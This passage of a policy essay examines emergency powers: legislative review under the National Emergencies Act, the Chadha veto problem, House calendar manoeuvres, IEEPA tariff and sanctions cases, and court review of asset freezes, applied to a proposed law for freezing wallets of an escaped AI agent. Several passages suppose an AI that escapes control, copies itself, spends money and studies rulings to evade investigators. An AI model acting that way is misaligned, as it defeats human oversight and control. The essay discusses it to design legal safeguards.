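A requirement for new facts can work without a vote, but somebody outside the agency has to enforce it. The SEC ignored the ten-day limit for two long periods before Sloan won his case. A freeze law with the same rule could let banks help enforce it by releasing them from any duty to obey a repeat order that did not state what had changed.

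The effect of a time limit depends on what other powers the government can use once it expires. After *Sloan*, the SEC could still keep investors from trading a suspicious stock for months, but it had to hold a hearing first. That is a good outcome for a time limit, since the people affected by a lasting restriction can respond to it. The emergency declarations on export controls had the opposite effect, moving the controls from a law that Congress had to renew to one that the president could renew alone. Section 301 falls somewhere between, with more conditions on using the power at the start but less pressure to stop using it.

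A freeze on a runaway AI agent's money could follow the SEC's model. A minister could freeze a wallet for about ten days, and only a judge could extend the freeze, after hearing from anyone who claimed the money. As with any strict limit, the law would also have to prevent the government from using IEEPA to avoid it.

In *Sloan*, the justices distinguished the SEC's 37 orders from a case in which it discovered a second, unrelated scheme and suspended trading again. The distinction matters more for AI than for shares because an agent can open new wallets in seconds. If the ten-day limit covered the whole incident, the minister's power would run out while the agent was still moving money. The limit would work better if it applied to each wallet, so that the minister could freeze a newly discovered one without a judge's approval but could not freeze an old one twice.

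On its own, that rule would let a minister keep freezing new wallets for years by citing one escaped agent, even though some of those wallets might belong to people with no connection to it. The power to freeze new wallets would therefore need its own end date. The legislature would have to decide whether the whole emergency is over, because a judge who sees one wallet at a time is poorly placed to do so.

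## Do legislatures use their power to review emergencies?

Congress has rarely reviewed national emergencies, although the National Emergencies Act (NEA) has required it to since 1976. The act requires each chamber to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, and gives members a fast way to force a vote. In nearly fifty years, Congress has ended one emergency this way, about a month before the president planned to end it himself.

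### How review was supposed to work

Under the National Emergencies Act (NEA), each house "shall meet to consider a vote" within six months of a declaration and every six months while the emergency lasts. Romano Mazzoli, a Kentucky Democrat, told the House in 1975 that members were "consciously and deliberately forcing ourselves" to face emergencies periodically. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes the fast-track procedure for these votes.

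1. A member of either chamber introduces a resolution to end the emergency, and it goes to a committee.
2. The committee has 15 calendar days to send it back. If it doesn't, a House member can ask the chamber to take the resolution away from the committee. In the Senate the committee loses it automatically.
3. The chamber votes within three more calendar days, and a simple majority is enough.
4. The other chamber then has the same deadlines.

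The 1976 act let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and which does not go to the president for signature or veto. If every member voted, 218 representatives and 51 senators were enough to end any emergency.

Congress hardly ever held the six-month meetings. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee, then chaired by Frank Church, reviewed the Iran emergency twice in 1980 and told President Carter both times that ending it was not warranted. The Congressional Research Service found no public record from the next 25 years of Congress or its committees discussing the end of any emergency. Both chambers now treat the clause as permission to vote every six months. If they took it literally, each would have to consider 94 votes a year, two for each of the 47 emergencies in force in June 2026.

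### How the president gained a veto

The Supreme Court undermined the 1976 system for ending emergencies in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, and an immigration judge let him stay in the country. The House overruled the judge by passing a resolution alone, as immigration law then allowed. The court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The NEA let Congress end emergencies by concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president, so that method was unconstitutional by the same reasoning.

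In 1985 Congress replaced the concurrent resolution with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Charles Mathias, who had led the 1970s inquiry with Church, sponsored the change. He argued that it made little practical difference, because a Congress and a president who disagreed would reach "the same point of impasse" either way. That was true only after *Chadha*, because under the original act majorities in both houses could have ended an emergency without the president's agreement.

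If every member votes, overriding a veto takes a two-thirds majority of 290 representatives and 67 senators. Either 146 representatives or 34 senators, who make up only about 6 per cent of the 535 members of Congress, can therefore sustain the veto and keep the emergency in force.

### The record of votes

Casey and colleagues found that members of Congress introduced one resolution to end an emergency between 1976 and 2018, and 15 over the next five years. The table lists the main votes up to February 2026. The tallies to 2023 come from the Congressional Research Service, which cites the Congressional Record. Monicken reported the first Senate vote of 2025 in the newsletter Inside Trade, and ASA's *Update on Tariffs* (2025) gives the three from October. The House vote on Canada is from the Congressional Record (2026).

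| Emergency | Votes to end it (for–against) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Southern border | House 245–182, 26 February 2019; Senate 59–41, 14 March 2019 | Trump vetoed it, and the House override failed 248–181 |
| Southern border | Senate 54–41, 25 September 2019; House 236–174, 27 September 2019 | Trump vetoed it, and the Senate override failed 53–36 |
| Covid-19 | Senate 48–47, 3 March 2022 | The House took no action |
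| Covid-19 | Senate 62–36, 15 November 2022 | The House took no action |
| Covid-19 | House 229–197, 1 February 2023; Senate 68–23, 29 March 2023 | Biden signed it on 10 April |
| Congo, Libya, Iraq, Yemen and Syria | House, five votes on 18 July 2023, with 26 to 30 members in favour each time | All five failed |
| Canada (tariffs) | Senate 51–48, 2 April 2025 | The House took no action |
| Trade deficit (worldwide tariffs) | Senate 49–49, 30 April 2025 | Failed on a tie |
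| Brazil (tariffs) | Senate 52–48, 28 October 2025 | The House took no action |
| Canada (tariffs) | Senate 50–46, 29 October 2025 | The House took no action |
| Trade deficit (worldwide tariffs) | Senate 51–47, 30 October 2025 | The House took no action |
| Canada (tariffs) | House 219–211, 11 February 2026 | Went to the Senate |

The border emergency is the clearest case of *Chadha* changing the result. Majorities in both chambers voted twice in 2019 to end it. Under the 1976 act's original rule, the first vote would have ended it that March, but it lasted until President Biden revoked it in January 2021. The first attempt to override the veto fell 38 votes short in the House, and the second fell seven short in the Senate. Some members may have voted for the resolutions only because they expected a veto, so the original rule might have produced smaller majorities.

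The Covid-19 emergency ended because Biden signed the resolution, although he opposed it and had already announced that the emergency would end on 11 May. If he had vetoed the resolution, the House would have needed 284 of the 426 votes cast to override him, and only 229 members had voted for it.

A veto of the February 2026 resolution on Canada would have been even less likely to be overridden. Supporters would have needed 287 votes and had 219, so nearly a third of the Republicans who voted against the resolution would have had to change sides. Nine days after the vote, the Supreme Court ruled against the IEEPA tariffs, which gave most of the resolution's supporters what they wanted without action by Congress.

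### Stopping the clock in the House

Each deadline in the National Emergencies Act (NEA) applies "unless such House shall otherwise determine by yeas and nays", and the Constitution in any case lets each chamber set its own rules. A simple majority in either chamber can therefore avoid holding the vote that the act guarantees.

House leaders can disable the deadlines for acting on a resolution to end an emergency by using a special rule, which is a resolution that sets the terms of debate for other bills. Democrats used one in June 2021, when the Arizona Republican Paul Gosar tried to end the Covid-19 emergency. Their first rule covered only Gosar's resolution, and two days later he introduced an identical resolution. The House then adopted a second rule that covered every resolution on that emergency for the rest of the Congress, which allowed it to ignore both of the Senate's 2022 votes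 to end the emergency.

In March 2025, Republicans used a more unusual method, according to Roll Call's *House majority rules* (2025). They added a clause to the rule for a bill to keep the government open. Under the clause, no day for the rest of that year's session would count as a "calendar day" for resolutions to end the emergencies behind the tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. The committee's fifteen-day deadline therefore could not arrive during that session. Gregory Meeks, the New York Democrat who had introduced the resolutions on Canada and Mexico, said that "time has literally stopped". Jim McGovern, who had chaired the Rules Committee when Democrats blocked Gosar, also objected.

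In April the House used nearly the same wording to protect the trade-deficit emergency from a vote until the end of September, and later used it again to protect the emergency until 31 January 2026, according to Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* (2026). On 10 February leaders tried again, with a clause that would have blocked votes until 31 July on emergencies declared on four dates in 2025, according to PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation. They put the clause in a rule for three unrelated bills, on policing, undersea cables and critical minerals. The rule failed by 214 votes to 217 because three Republicans joined all 214 Democrats, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Tuesday, February 10th, 2026* (2026). The House voted on the Canada emergency the next day, a year and ten days after Trump had declared it.

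The Senate held its votes during that year because its leaders have less control. Senators usually set the time for debating a resolution by unanimous agreement, so any one of them can object and insist on the NEA's timetable. The guarantee of a vote therefore works in the Senate, but a resolution has to pass both chambers.

An expiry date in a statute would be harder to tamper with. A House rule can set how the House counts days for its own business, but it cannot change the date when a law ends an emergency. Only another law could do that, and it would need the Senate and the president as well.

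### Why Congress so rarely votes

The veto is the most obvious explanation for the lack of votes. Members have little reason to spend floor time and annoy a president over a resolution that will probably fail. Nobody introduced a resolution in the years before *Chadha* either, when a simple majority would have been enough, but this is weak evidence against this explanation. The only emergencies declared in those years concerned Iran, and few members would have wanted to end them during the hostage crisis.

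The threat of a vote can also influence a president. In September 2005, after Hurricane Katrina, President George W. Bush suspended a law on minimum pay for federal construction work in the areas the storm had hit. George Miller, a California Democrat, introduced a resolution to end that emergency on 20 October. Bush revoked it on 3 November, 14 days later and just before Miller could have tried to force a vote. Some Republicans had also opposed the suspension, so the threat of a vote may not have been the cause. But counting votes misses any case in which a president backs down first, and the House can now remove that pressure by stopping the count of days before a member can force a vote.

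Party loyalty explains the contested cases well. In February 2026, 423 of the 430 House members who voted on the Canada emergency sided with their party. The exceptions were six Republicans and one Democrat, Jared Golden of Maine. Trump had warned that Republicans who voted against tariffs would "seriously suffer the consequences" at election time, including in primaries. The Daily Signal's *House Votes to Revoke Trump's Tariff Power* (2026) notes that one of the six, Thomas Massie, already faced a challenger backed by Trump, and that two others, Dan Newhouse and Don Bacon, were not running again. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky, who wants emergencies to lapse unless Congress approves them, told Roll Call that "people treat emergencies depending on who the president is" and that his idea had been unpopular with Democrats under Biden and was now unpopular with Republicans.

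Party loyalty was weaker in 2019, when 12 Republican senators voted to end President Trump's border emergency. Only four voted to end his emergency over Canada in the first vote on it, in April 2025. The change may reflect Trump's stronger hold on his party, or it may reflect the different subjects, since Trump used the border emergency to spend money that Congress had refused to provide.

The form of the vote also makes it easy for members to stay loyal. The resolution on Canada was one sentence ending the whole emergency. In the debate (Congressional Record, 2026), Meeks talked about grocery prices, while Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, talked about deaths from fentanyl and insisted that the resolution was "not a debate about tariffs". A member who took the drug problem seriously but disliked the tariffs could not vote for that position. Congress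 would face the same difficulty if some members wanted to keep a freeze on an AI agent's money but end the power to freeze new wallets.

Congress leaves most sanctions alone, and neither the veto nor party loyalty explains why. On 18 July 2023 the House voted for the first time on emergencies declared under IEEPA, the asset-freezing law, and debated each of the five for up to half an hour. The most successful resolution to end an emergency, on Libya, got 30 of 418 votes. Members of both parties evidently wanted the sanctions to continue, or at least did not want to be blamed for ending them.

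In many cases, ending the emergency would also release the frozen money. IEEPA lets the president keep some property blocked to settle legal claims, but Casey and colleagues say it is unclear how far that exception reaches. They calculate that emergencies under the NEA last more than nine years on average, but only three years if sanctions emergencies are excluded. They suggest that Congress could create a separate, non-emergency authority to keep assets frozen.

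The same problem would arise with a runaway AI agent. If every wallet freeze depended on the emergency declaration, legislators could end the minister's power only by releasing all the wallets at once, and few would vote for that while any copy of the agent might still be running. A law could avoid this by letting freezes extended by a judge continue after the emergency ends.

Inattention must explain some of Congress's silence, since it never holds its six-monthly reviews and so cannot have approved each emergency on its merits. No member introduced a resolution against an IEEPA emergency until 2023, 46 years after the law passed. By then more than thirty such emergencies were in force, many over conflicts that most members seldom had reason to think about.

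Casey and colleagues, who write for Congress and leave the choice to it, note that Congress's silence and its frequent instructions to use IEEPA may indicate approval. If so, the act is a useful way to carry out what Congress wants. Goitein agrees that Congress has largely acquiesced in the routine use of IEEPA for sanctions. But she argues that presidents' own restraint was the main protection against abuse of other emergency powers before 2019, and that Congress had no effective check once a president abandoned that restraint.

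The votes show that some emergencies continue with legislators' support and others continue despite their objections. In 2023 the House was free to end five sanctions programmes and voted by huge margins to keep them all, so it would be unfair to call that a failure of review. Both chambers objected to the border wall emergency, but it continued. On the tariffs, House leaders prevented members from voting for most of a year, and the majority changed the House calendar to do so, which makes the lack of a vote poor evidence of approval.

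### Do approval rules change what governments do?

Comparing countries might show whether governments behave better when another body must approve an emergency. Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, economists at Aarhus and Hamburg, have done the most systematic work on this. Their paper *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2018) found that about nine in ten constitutions now contain emergency provisions. Their index of these provisions measures how hard an emergency is to declare, including who may declare it, on what grounds, and whether another body such as parliament must agree. It also measures what the government gains, such as power to suspend rights or dissolve the legislature.

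In *Emergencies* (2022), Bjørnskov and Voigt then compared the index with deaths in natural disasters, controlling for each disaster's severity. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, although they had expected stronger emergency powers to save lives. The association was stronger where emergencies were easy to declare. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for extending their power.

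That finding counts against Posner and Vermeule's trust in an unconstrained executive. It is consistent with approval rules doing some good, but it does not show that they do. An approval rule is only one part of the index, and countries that require approval may also have freer newspapers or better hospitals. Constitutions rarely change, so few countries can be compared before and after a reform. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because frequent deadly disasters may lead a country to give its government stronger powers.

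An index of constitutional texts also misses ordinary statutes, such as the US National Emergencies Act (NEA). Germany fought Covid-19 mainly under an infection-control law, without declaring a constitutional emergency. A government that dislikes an approval rule may use a law that has none. Deaths after an earthquake are also a very indirect measure of what matters in a financial freeze, such as how long innocent people wait for their money.

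### What the American states could settle

American states offer a closer comparison because they share a legal tradition, their governors declare emergencies often, and several changed their rules at about the same time. Pennsylvania's change seems to address the problem raised by *Chadha*. In June 2020 its legislature passed a resolution to end Governor Tom Wolf's Covid-19 emergency, but the state's supreme court ruled that the resolution needed Wolf's signature. In May 2021 voters amended the state constitution so that an emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one sooner without the governor's signature. The legislature ended the Covid-19 emergency in June 2021.

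The new rule soon ended another emergency. Wolf had declared one over opioid addiction in January 2018 and renewed it every 90 days. Under the amendment he needed the legislature's approval to renew it again, but Republican leaders declined to hold a vote, and the emergency lapsed in August 2021. Under the old rule he could have renewed it alone, as presidents do.

Kentucky and Ohio also passed limits in 2021. Kentucky's law ends many of a governor's emergency orders after 30 days unless the legislature approves them, and Ohio's ends an emergency after 90 days unless the legislature extends it.

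Governors may keep emergency orders going for months despite such limits, until a lawsuit succeeds, as happened in two states that had limits before the pandemic. Michigan's legislature refused to extend Governor Gretchen Whitmer's emergency in April 2020. She declared it again, and also relied on a 1945 law with no time limit, until the state's supreme court ruled against her in October. In Wisconsin, Governor Tony Evers issued a series of new declarations when the 60-day limit ran out. The state's supreme court held in March 2021 that he could not do so over the same emergency without the legislature.

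A proper study would follow every emergency declared in all fifty states for several years before and after 2021. It would record how long each lasted, whether the legislature voted, and whether the governor continued the same measures under another law. The comparison would need care because most of the new limits came from Republican legislatures, often facing Democratic governors, when the pandemic was already receding. In Ohio, however, a Republican legislature overrode a Republican governor's veto to pass the limit. The most informative cases would be states where one party controls both the legislature and the governorship. Approval rules restrain governors even without party conflict if those legislatures sometimes refuse an extension, or if governors request fewer because they expect questions. If the legislatures approve every request, a vote would protect people from a long freeze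 mainly when the government's opponents control a chamber.

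## Do courts enforce the conditions for declaring an emergency?

When a legislature will not vote on an emergency, people harmed by the emergency measures can still go to court. A business owner whose account the government has frozen might ask a judge to decide whether an emergency exists, whether the law lets the government freeze money in response, and whether officials had good reason to freeze that particular account.

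American judges have nearly always let the president decide whether an emergency exists. They are stricter about which measures a law allows, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down worldwide tariffs solely because the law did not authorize them. Judges also check whether officials picked the right target, though how closely they check varies widely between countries and laws.

### Is there an emergency?

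In August 1971 Richard Nixon declared an emergency over the balance of payments and put a 10 per cent surcharge on dutiable imports. Yoshida International, a zipper importer, sued for a refund. As the Federal Circuit recounted in *V.O.S. Selections, Inc. v. Trump* (2025), Nixon's proclamation did not cite the Trading with the Enemy Act, and government lawyers relied on it only after the company had sued. The surcharge lasted less than five months, but the case continued until 1975, when an appeals court ruled for the government.

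The judges in *Yoshida* declined to "review the bona fides of a declaration of an emergency by the President", but they did ask whether the surcharge bore a reasonable relation to the emergency. They found that it did, because a tax on imports directly affects what a country pays abroad. They also stressed that the surcharge was temporary and never raised a duty above the rates Congress had approved.

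*Regan v. Wald* (1984) concerned the embargo on Cuba, which rested on the 1917 act and Truman's 1950 declaration of emergency. In 1977 Congress had let presidents keep using the powers they were already using against Cuba. In 1982 the Reagan administration restricted spending on trips there, which stopped most tourism and business travel. Ruth Wald and other Americans who wanted to go argued that this was a new restriction, so the president first had to declare a new emergency under IEEPA.

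The Supreme Court ruled against them five to four. Justice Rehnquist accepted the State Department's view that Cuba was supporting armed violence in the region, and wrote that judges should rarely second-guess such assessments. The dissenters thought Congress had meant only to preserve old restrictions, and that presidents had to follow IEEPA's procedures to add new ones.

British judges have drawn a similar line. After September 2001 Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial, which it could lawfully do only in a "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". In 2004 eight of the nine law lords who heard the challenge accepted, or declined to reject, the government's claim that there was an emergency. Most of the eight still ruled against the detentions, because British suspects who posed the same danger remained free.

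In the recent tariff cases, the Trump administration argued that judges could not review a declaration of emergency at all. Benn Steil, in *What is an “International Emergency,” and Who Gets to Decide?*, objects that on this view even "mere presidential distemper" could justify vast powers over the economy.

Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to the president without some standard to limit it. Four federal appeals courts have rejected claims that IEEPA does so in published decisions, and one of them reasoned in 2006 that the act meaningfully constrains the president. Judge Richard Taranto, who voted to uphold the tariffs when the case reached the Federal Circuit, doubted that procedural steps such as declaring an emergency and reporting to Congress could be a sufficient limit by themselves. IEEPA's validity therefore depends partly on the requirement of an "unusual and extraordinary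 threat", yet no court appears to have struck down an IEEPA emergency for failing to meet it.

### Does the law allow the measure?

The Supreme Court first interpreted IEEPA in a case that arose from the Iran hostage crisis. President Carter declared an emergency over the crisis in 1979 and froze the Iranian government's assets in the United States. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, sued Iran for about $3.4 million and obtained court orders that held Iranian banks' property as security. The agreement that freed the hostages in January 1981 required the United States to cancel such orders, transfer the assets and send the claims to a new international tribunal.

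In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) the Court held that IEEPA allowed the president to cancel the orders and transfer the assets. It accepted that frozen property could serve as a "bargaining chip" with a hostile country. Nothing in IEEPA authorised suspending the lawsuits, but the Court upheld the suspension anyway, partly because Congress had long accepted presidents' practice of settling claims against foreign governments. Ruling against the president would have endangered the hostage agreement.

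Judges were less accommodating in 2020, when President Trump used IEEPA against the video app TikTok. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions because the act exempts informational materials, but neither judge overturned the emergency declaration.

In early 2025, Trump declared the two emergencies at issue in the tariff case. One concerned illegal drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, and he responded with duties of 25 per cent on most Canadian and Mexican imports and 10 per cent on most Chinese ones. The other concerned trade deficits, and he responded with duties of at least 10 per cent on imports from all trading partners. He changed the rates often, and two increases within about a week brought the total on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent.

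In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six justices held that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government relied on the words "regulate" and "importation", which stand 16 words apart in the act. Chief Justice Roberts gave several reasons why "regulate" does not include taxing:

- Congress listed many specific powers in IEEPA and did not mention tariffs or duties.
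- The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. The SEC may regulate share trading, for example, but cannot tax it.
- IEEPA covers exports as well as imports, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.
- No president had used the act to impose a tariff in almost fifty years.

Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authority from Congress to claim a power of great economic or political importance. Roberts rejected the government's request for an exception for emergency statutes, observing that on the government's reading a president could impose unlimited tariffs by making a declaration that no court could review and only a veto-proof majority in Congress could end. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory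 interpretation was enough. The passages on the doctrine had only three votes and so do not bind later courts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).

Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, argued in dissent that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports, and that a court had upheld Nixon's surcharge in *Yoshida* two years before Congress put the same words into IEEPA. He also found it absurd that a president could block every import from China but could not impose a one-dollar tariff on any of them. Roberts answered that tariffs raise revenue, which makes them fundamentally different from the act's other powers, and that one limited ruling by a specialised court could not settle what the phrase meant.

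Thomas added in a separate dissent that Congress may freely delegate power over imports, because importing is a privilege and not a core private right. Kavanaugh predicted that presidents could impose most of the same tariffs under other laws, and Trump began doing so the same day.

### What the tariff ruling left open

The Court left both declarations in place without deciding whether drug trafficking or trade deficits were unusual and extraordinary threats. Kavanaugh noted in a footnote that the majority had not addressed that argument, which he considered insubstantial.

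The decision gives little help to the business owner with the frozen account. IEEPA expressly authorizes blocking, and the majority described sanctions on foreign actors as normal uses of the act. Jackson concluded from the 1970s committee reports that Congress had meant to grant a power "to freeze and control foreign property transactions". The owner would have to challenge the emergency itself, deny that any foreigner had an interest in the account, or show that officials had chosen the wrong target.

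Another possible argument is that a measure does not address the declared threat, since a president may use IEEPA only "to deal with" that threat. The Court of International Trade, the first court to rule on the worldwide tariffs, struck down the drug tariffs on this ground on 28 May 2025, in an opinion that the government attached to its Supreme Court petition in *Trump v. VOS* (2025). The states that sued did not deny that trafficking was an unusual and extraordinary threat, but argued that taxing lawful goods did nothing about it. The judges agreed, writing that a dam deals with flooding by holding back a river, but that collecting duty on legal imports has no such direct connection with arresting smugglers.

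The government replied that the tariffs put pressure on Canada, Mexico and China to act. The judges thought accepting this argument would make the limit meaningless, because a president could justify almost any burden as a way to apply pressure.

The judges also explained why they could review the question. When a statute lets officials act on their own opinion of certain facts, courts have traditionally let only those officials judge the facts. But IEEPA allows the president to use its powers only to deal with a threat, and does not say that he may act when he "finds" or "determines" that one exists. The government argued that even without court review, the condition bound the president and could guide Congress. The judges answered that Congress should not have to pass new laws to enforce the limits in its old ones.

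The higher courts decided the case on other grounds, so nobody knows whether this test would survive an appeal. *Dames & Moore* is a serious problem for it, because Iran's frozen assets gave the president leverage that helped to free the hostages. A defender of the test could reply that those assets belonged to the government holding the hostages, whereas American importers paid the tariffs.

The test would distinguish quite well between proper and improper uses of a power to freeze AI-controlled money. Freezing a wallet deals directly with an AI agent that is using it to rent servers. Freezing a developer's payroll account until the company accepts new contract terms is leverage, much like the Pentagon's threats against Anthropic. A drafter who wants to prohibit that should do so expressly, because the words "deal with" may not be enough.

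### Did officials choose the right target?

American courts do review the choice of targets, but deferentially. In December 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of the Holy Land Foundation, a large Muslim charity in Texas, for supporting Hamas. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2003. The judges asked only whether the Treasury had acted arbitrarily or without substantial evidence, and they let it rely on hearsay and on classified material that the charity never saw. A jury convicted the foundation and five of its leaders in 2008, so the deference did not obviously produce a wrong result. But a charity that could have rebutted the classified evidence would have had no way to do so without seeing it.

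Judges have reviewed some of the conditions for designating a foreign terrorist organisation but not others. The Secretary of State must find that a group is foreign, that it engages in terrorism and that its terrorism threatens Americans or national security. In a case brought in the 1990s by the People's Mojahedin of Iran, an exiled opposition group, the appeals court in Washington checked whether the record supported the first two findings but refused to review the third. In 2010 the same court sent a later decision back to the State Department because it had not let the group see and answer the unclassified evidence beforehand.

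Judges may examine the government's evidence more closely when the law defines who can be targeted. In 2021 Judge Rudolph Contreras blocked an investment ban on Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker that the Pentagon had listed as a military company. The statute required an affiliation with the Chinese military. In a short memo, the Pentagon relied on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence and on an award to its founder, but Contreras found that neither proved such an affiliation.

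European courts often ask more of the government. Under the proportionality test, a measure must serve an important aim, be rationally connected to it, intrude no more than necessary, and bring benefits that justify its harm. In 2009 the British Treasury ordered the country's financial firms to stop dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank that it linked to Iran's nuclear programme. The UK Supreme Court accepted in 2013 that the programme was a danger, but a majority found that the Treasury had no good explanation for singling out this bank when other Iranian banks posed much the same risk. The court also held that the Treasury should have let the bank respond before making the order.

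But a proportionality test does not guarantee close scrutiny. In March 2022 Britain froze the assets of Eugene Shvidler, a British businessman, because of his links to the Russian billionaire Roman Abramovich and his time on the board of the steel company Evraz. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court upheld the freeze by four to one. The majority gave ministers wide latitude and accepted that sanctions on many individuals could together put pressure on Russia. Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought the government had not justified such a severe and indefinite restriction on a citizen who had broken no law. The American trade judges had rejected an argument similar to the majority's, also about pressure, two months earlier.

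The EU Court of Justice has focused on evidence. In October 2001 a UN committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his funds. The court ruled for him in 2008 because nobody had told him the reasons or given him a fair chance to contest them. The European Commission then sent him a summary of the reasons and kept his funds frozen. In 2013 the court ruled for him again. It held that at least one reason must be specific and have a "sufficiently solid factual basis", and that the authorities must produce the evidence if the target disputes it. They had produced none to support the allegations against him. By then the UN had removed him from its list, after 11 years.

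### Writing a condition that a judge can check

These cases suggest that a legislature should put its firmest limits on the emergency measures themselves, rather than on the conditions for declaring an emergency. If a law allows a minister to freeze a named wallet for ten days, a judge can easily see that a 20-day freeze breaks it. If the law requires an "unusual and extraordinary" threat, the judge has to decide how bad the threat must be, with little guidance from the statute.

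The evidence that courts enforce limits on emergency measures more readily than the conditions for declaring an emergency is weaker than it first looks. The tariff case involved taxation, a power the Constitution gives to Congress, and that influenced at least three justices. Once the Court had ruled out tariffs, it had no need to examine the emergencies, so its silence on them does not show that it never would. In *Dames & Moore* the Court let the president go beyond the listed measures. Judges also sometimes enforce the conditions for using emergency powers. Canadian courts rejected the 2022 declaration over the truckers' protests, and the U.S. Court of International Trade tested whether a trade deficit met the condition for the Section 122 tariffs in *The State of Oregon v. United States* (2026).

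Drafters could therefore make a trigger easier to enforce by stating the required facts instead of asking for an official's opinion of them. Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act depends on what the Secretary "determines", and on the trade judges' reasoning, that word gives a court reason to defer. A freeze law could say that the power exists only if an AI system is spending from the wallet in question and no authorised person can stop the system. A judge could then examine both facts directly.

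Requiring a written record also helps, but mainly when the law lists what the record must contain. Judge Contreras could compare the Pentagon's memo with the statutory definition, and Judge Lin could see that Hegseth's notices to Congress left out the discussion the law required. Officials can learn to write fuller memos, but those would still give the owner of a wallet more claims to test and stop the government from inventing a new reason later.

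The standard of proof may matter more than either. Shvidler's freeze required only reasonable grounds to suspect that he was involved with a Russian-linked business or associated with someone who was. A judge who applies such a low standard faithfully will uphold many freezes on people who have done nothing wrong. That may be acceptable for the first few days of a freeze, but after that a law could require the government to prove that the escaped system probably controls the wallet.

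Secret evidence makes judicial review harder but need not prevent it. IEEPA allows the government to show classified evidence to a judge in private. In the Bank Mellat case, the UK Supreme Court held its first secret session, at the government's request, to consider a closed judgment from a lower court. Lord Neuberger later wrote that nothing in it could have affected the outcome. This is a good reason to require judges to read secret material before accepting that it is decisive.

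A court can read secret evidence, but that does not help the owner of the frozen funds answer it. British courts use special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded person but generally cannot discuss it with them. This protection would be weak if the evidence were a payment pattern that only the owner could explain. An escaped AI system might read a published ruling to learn how investigators had found its wallet. That is a good reason to keep the method secret for a time, while still telling the owner which payments caused the freeze.

 

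Technical evidence is a smaller obstacle than secrecy. Courts already hear disputes about source code and cryptocurrency tracing, with experts on each side. The trade judges noted that they regularly review whether imports threaten an American industry with "material injury", which involves much economic forecasting. A judge could appoint an independent expert to examine server logs and wallet records. Cases would be harder when the developer holds most of the evidence and wants to avoid blame for the escape.

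### How far should judges defer?

Roberts conceded in the tariff ruling that the justices "claim no special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs". A judge would know even less about whether a model could copy itself to another country overnight. The ministry would know more, as Posner and Vermeule stress, but it might be unable to share what it knew in time. Kavanaugh argued that Congress deliberately writes broad foreign-affairs laws because it cannot predict what presidents will face, and that a judge who reads them narrowly frustrates that choice. He thought Congress could restrain a president itself by refusing to fund a policy, though a freeze needs little funding.

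These are strong reasons for a judge to accept the government's estimate of how dangerous an escaped system is, but they do not apply to ordinary questions of ownership, and speed matters only for the first order. A law could tell courts to give weight to the ministry's assessment of the danger but to decide for themselves who controls the money, much as the judges in the People's Mojahedin case separated the group's conduct from its threat to national security.

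### The ruling that would settle the question

A useful test case would involve a measure that IEEPA plainly allows, so that the Supreme Court could not avoid ruling on the emergency by ruling against the measure. An American whose assets the government had frozen could argue that the declared threat was neither unusual nor extraordinary, or that the freeze did not deal with it. The order would have to remain in force, and the owner would need to show that ending it would release the assets. More tariff cases are unlikely to help. In February the Congressional Research Service described one pending challenge to Trump's use of IEEPA, over the duty exemption for parcels worth up to $800, but it too concerns which measures the act allows.

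If the Court held that judges cannot review the threat, phrases like "unusual and extraordinary" would restrain only presidents who chose to respect them. If it allowed review but required great deference, a president would at least need to put some evidence on the record. If it ruled that judges must decide for themselves whether the threat meets the statutory test, the trigger would become a real limit, but dozens of existing sanctions emergencies would be at risk. That risk gives the Court a strong reason to keep looking for narrower grounds.

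## Do purpose limits keep financial powers from spreading?

American judges rarely question whether an emergency exists, so a legislature may prefer to control a power through a purpose limitation, a clause naming the one purpose for which officials can use it. A narrow law for freezing a runaway AI agent's money would need such a clause to guard against mission creep, the gradual spread of a power to targets the legislature never intended.

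Four financial laws offer some evidence. An American law and a British one let officials freeze money, while a transatlantic agreement on payment data and an American law on bank records let them search for it. A government dealing with an escaped AI system would need both powers, because it would have to find a wallet before freezing it.

### A purpose that the president defines

IEEPA has a strict purpose clause. Section 1701(b) limits the act's powers to the threat named in a declared emergency and forbids using them "for any other purpose". A new threat requires a new declaration, so a president cannot stretch one emergency to cover new threats, as Truman's successors did with his.

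The range of targets has still grown greatly. The first emergency, in 1979, blocked the property of Iran's government, and in the 1980s presidents used the act against other countries, including Nicaragua, Libya and Panama. The Brennan Center's list shows targets expanding beyond countries in 1995, when President Clinton declared one emergency over terrorists who threatened the Middle East peace process and another over drug traffickers. Later presidents added hackers and, as Casey and colleagues note, people associated with the International Criminal Court.

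President Trump declared the first emergency over the International Criminal Court in June 2020, when the court was investigating American forces in Afghanistan. The US government froze the assets of the court's chief prosecutor and one of her colleagues. President Biden ended that emergency in 2021, but Trump declared another in February 2025, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. By the end of that year the government had sanctioned 11 of the court's judges and prosecutors.

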